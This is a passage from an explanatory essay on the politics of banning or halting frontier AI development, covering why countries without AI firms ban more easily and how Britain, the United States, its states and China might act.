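Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each depend on countries they would have to defy. Taiwan relies on American arms and South Korea on an American garrison. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so Washington could cut off a vital part. The Dutch government has refused to let ASML sell those machines to China, but with American encouragement. In 2025 the government acted on its own initiative and ordered control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia. China blocked exports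 of Nexperia's chips, European carmakers warned of stoppages, and the Dutch suspended the order within two months. A Dutch embargo on the United States would bring far heavier pressure.

### Why the easiest bans stop the least

In November 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 to ban superintelligence. The mayor vetoed the ordinance, saying that it did not explain how the city would find violations and that monitoring private digital activity would be troubling. Its author conceded that it was unenforceable but hoped other cities would act (Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026)). The council could agree unanimously partly because Bloomington had no frontier laboratory to lose.

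Countries face the same incentives on a larger scale. In a country with large AI companies, their employees, investors, suppliers and tax payments all weigh against a ban, as does the belief that the country is winning the AI race. A country with no AI companies would lose almost nothing from a ban. Nuclear weapons follow a similar pattern. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty prohibiting them, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

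A speaker before a Canadian parliamentary committee asked what Canadians could do about advances driven mostly by entities outside their borders (House of Commons of Canada (2026)). One answer is to keep companies from moving there to escape a halt elsewhere. If the United States halted, its companies would look for somewhere else to train, and Canada, Britain, France and Japan would be obvious choices. Bans in those countries would stop little today but would make a later American halt harder to escape. They could pass such laws now, with a clause that brings the full restrictions into force when the United States acts. Their governments would have to give up the hope of attracting the displaced companies, which may be the main sacrifice for a country with little AI of its own.

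### What could change the order

Of the countries with any frontier development, Britain is currently the most likely to pass a ban first, but its chances are poor. An incident worse than the Hugging Face break-in could improve them. Lawmakers responded to the break-in within weeks, but governments then took up inspection powers and kill switches rather than a halt. An attack that killed people might lead to a halt, or to stronger versions of the same measures.

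In the United States, much depends on who wins the presidency in 2028. Possible candidates, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, have already published AI plans. The leading AI companies could also influence the debate. TechRadar notes that OpenAI has described gradually raising limits on intelligence as safety techniques improve, which is closer to Sanders's pause than to his permanent ban. A bill containing only the pause might attract some of the Republicans it would need.

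An American state could move before Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more states in November. California matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A state halt would be easier to escape than a national one because a company could move its researchers to another state, such as Texas. A federal law could also override a state halt.

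China's position could change fastest, because few people would have to change their minds. If its leaders came to see an uncontrollable AI system as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, they could order a halt without a vote, a court challenge or a compensation bill.
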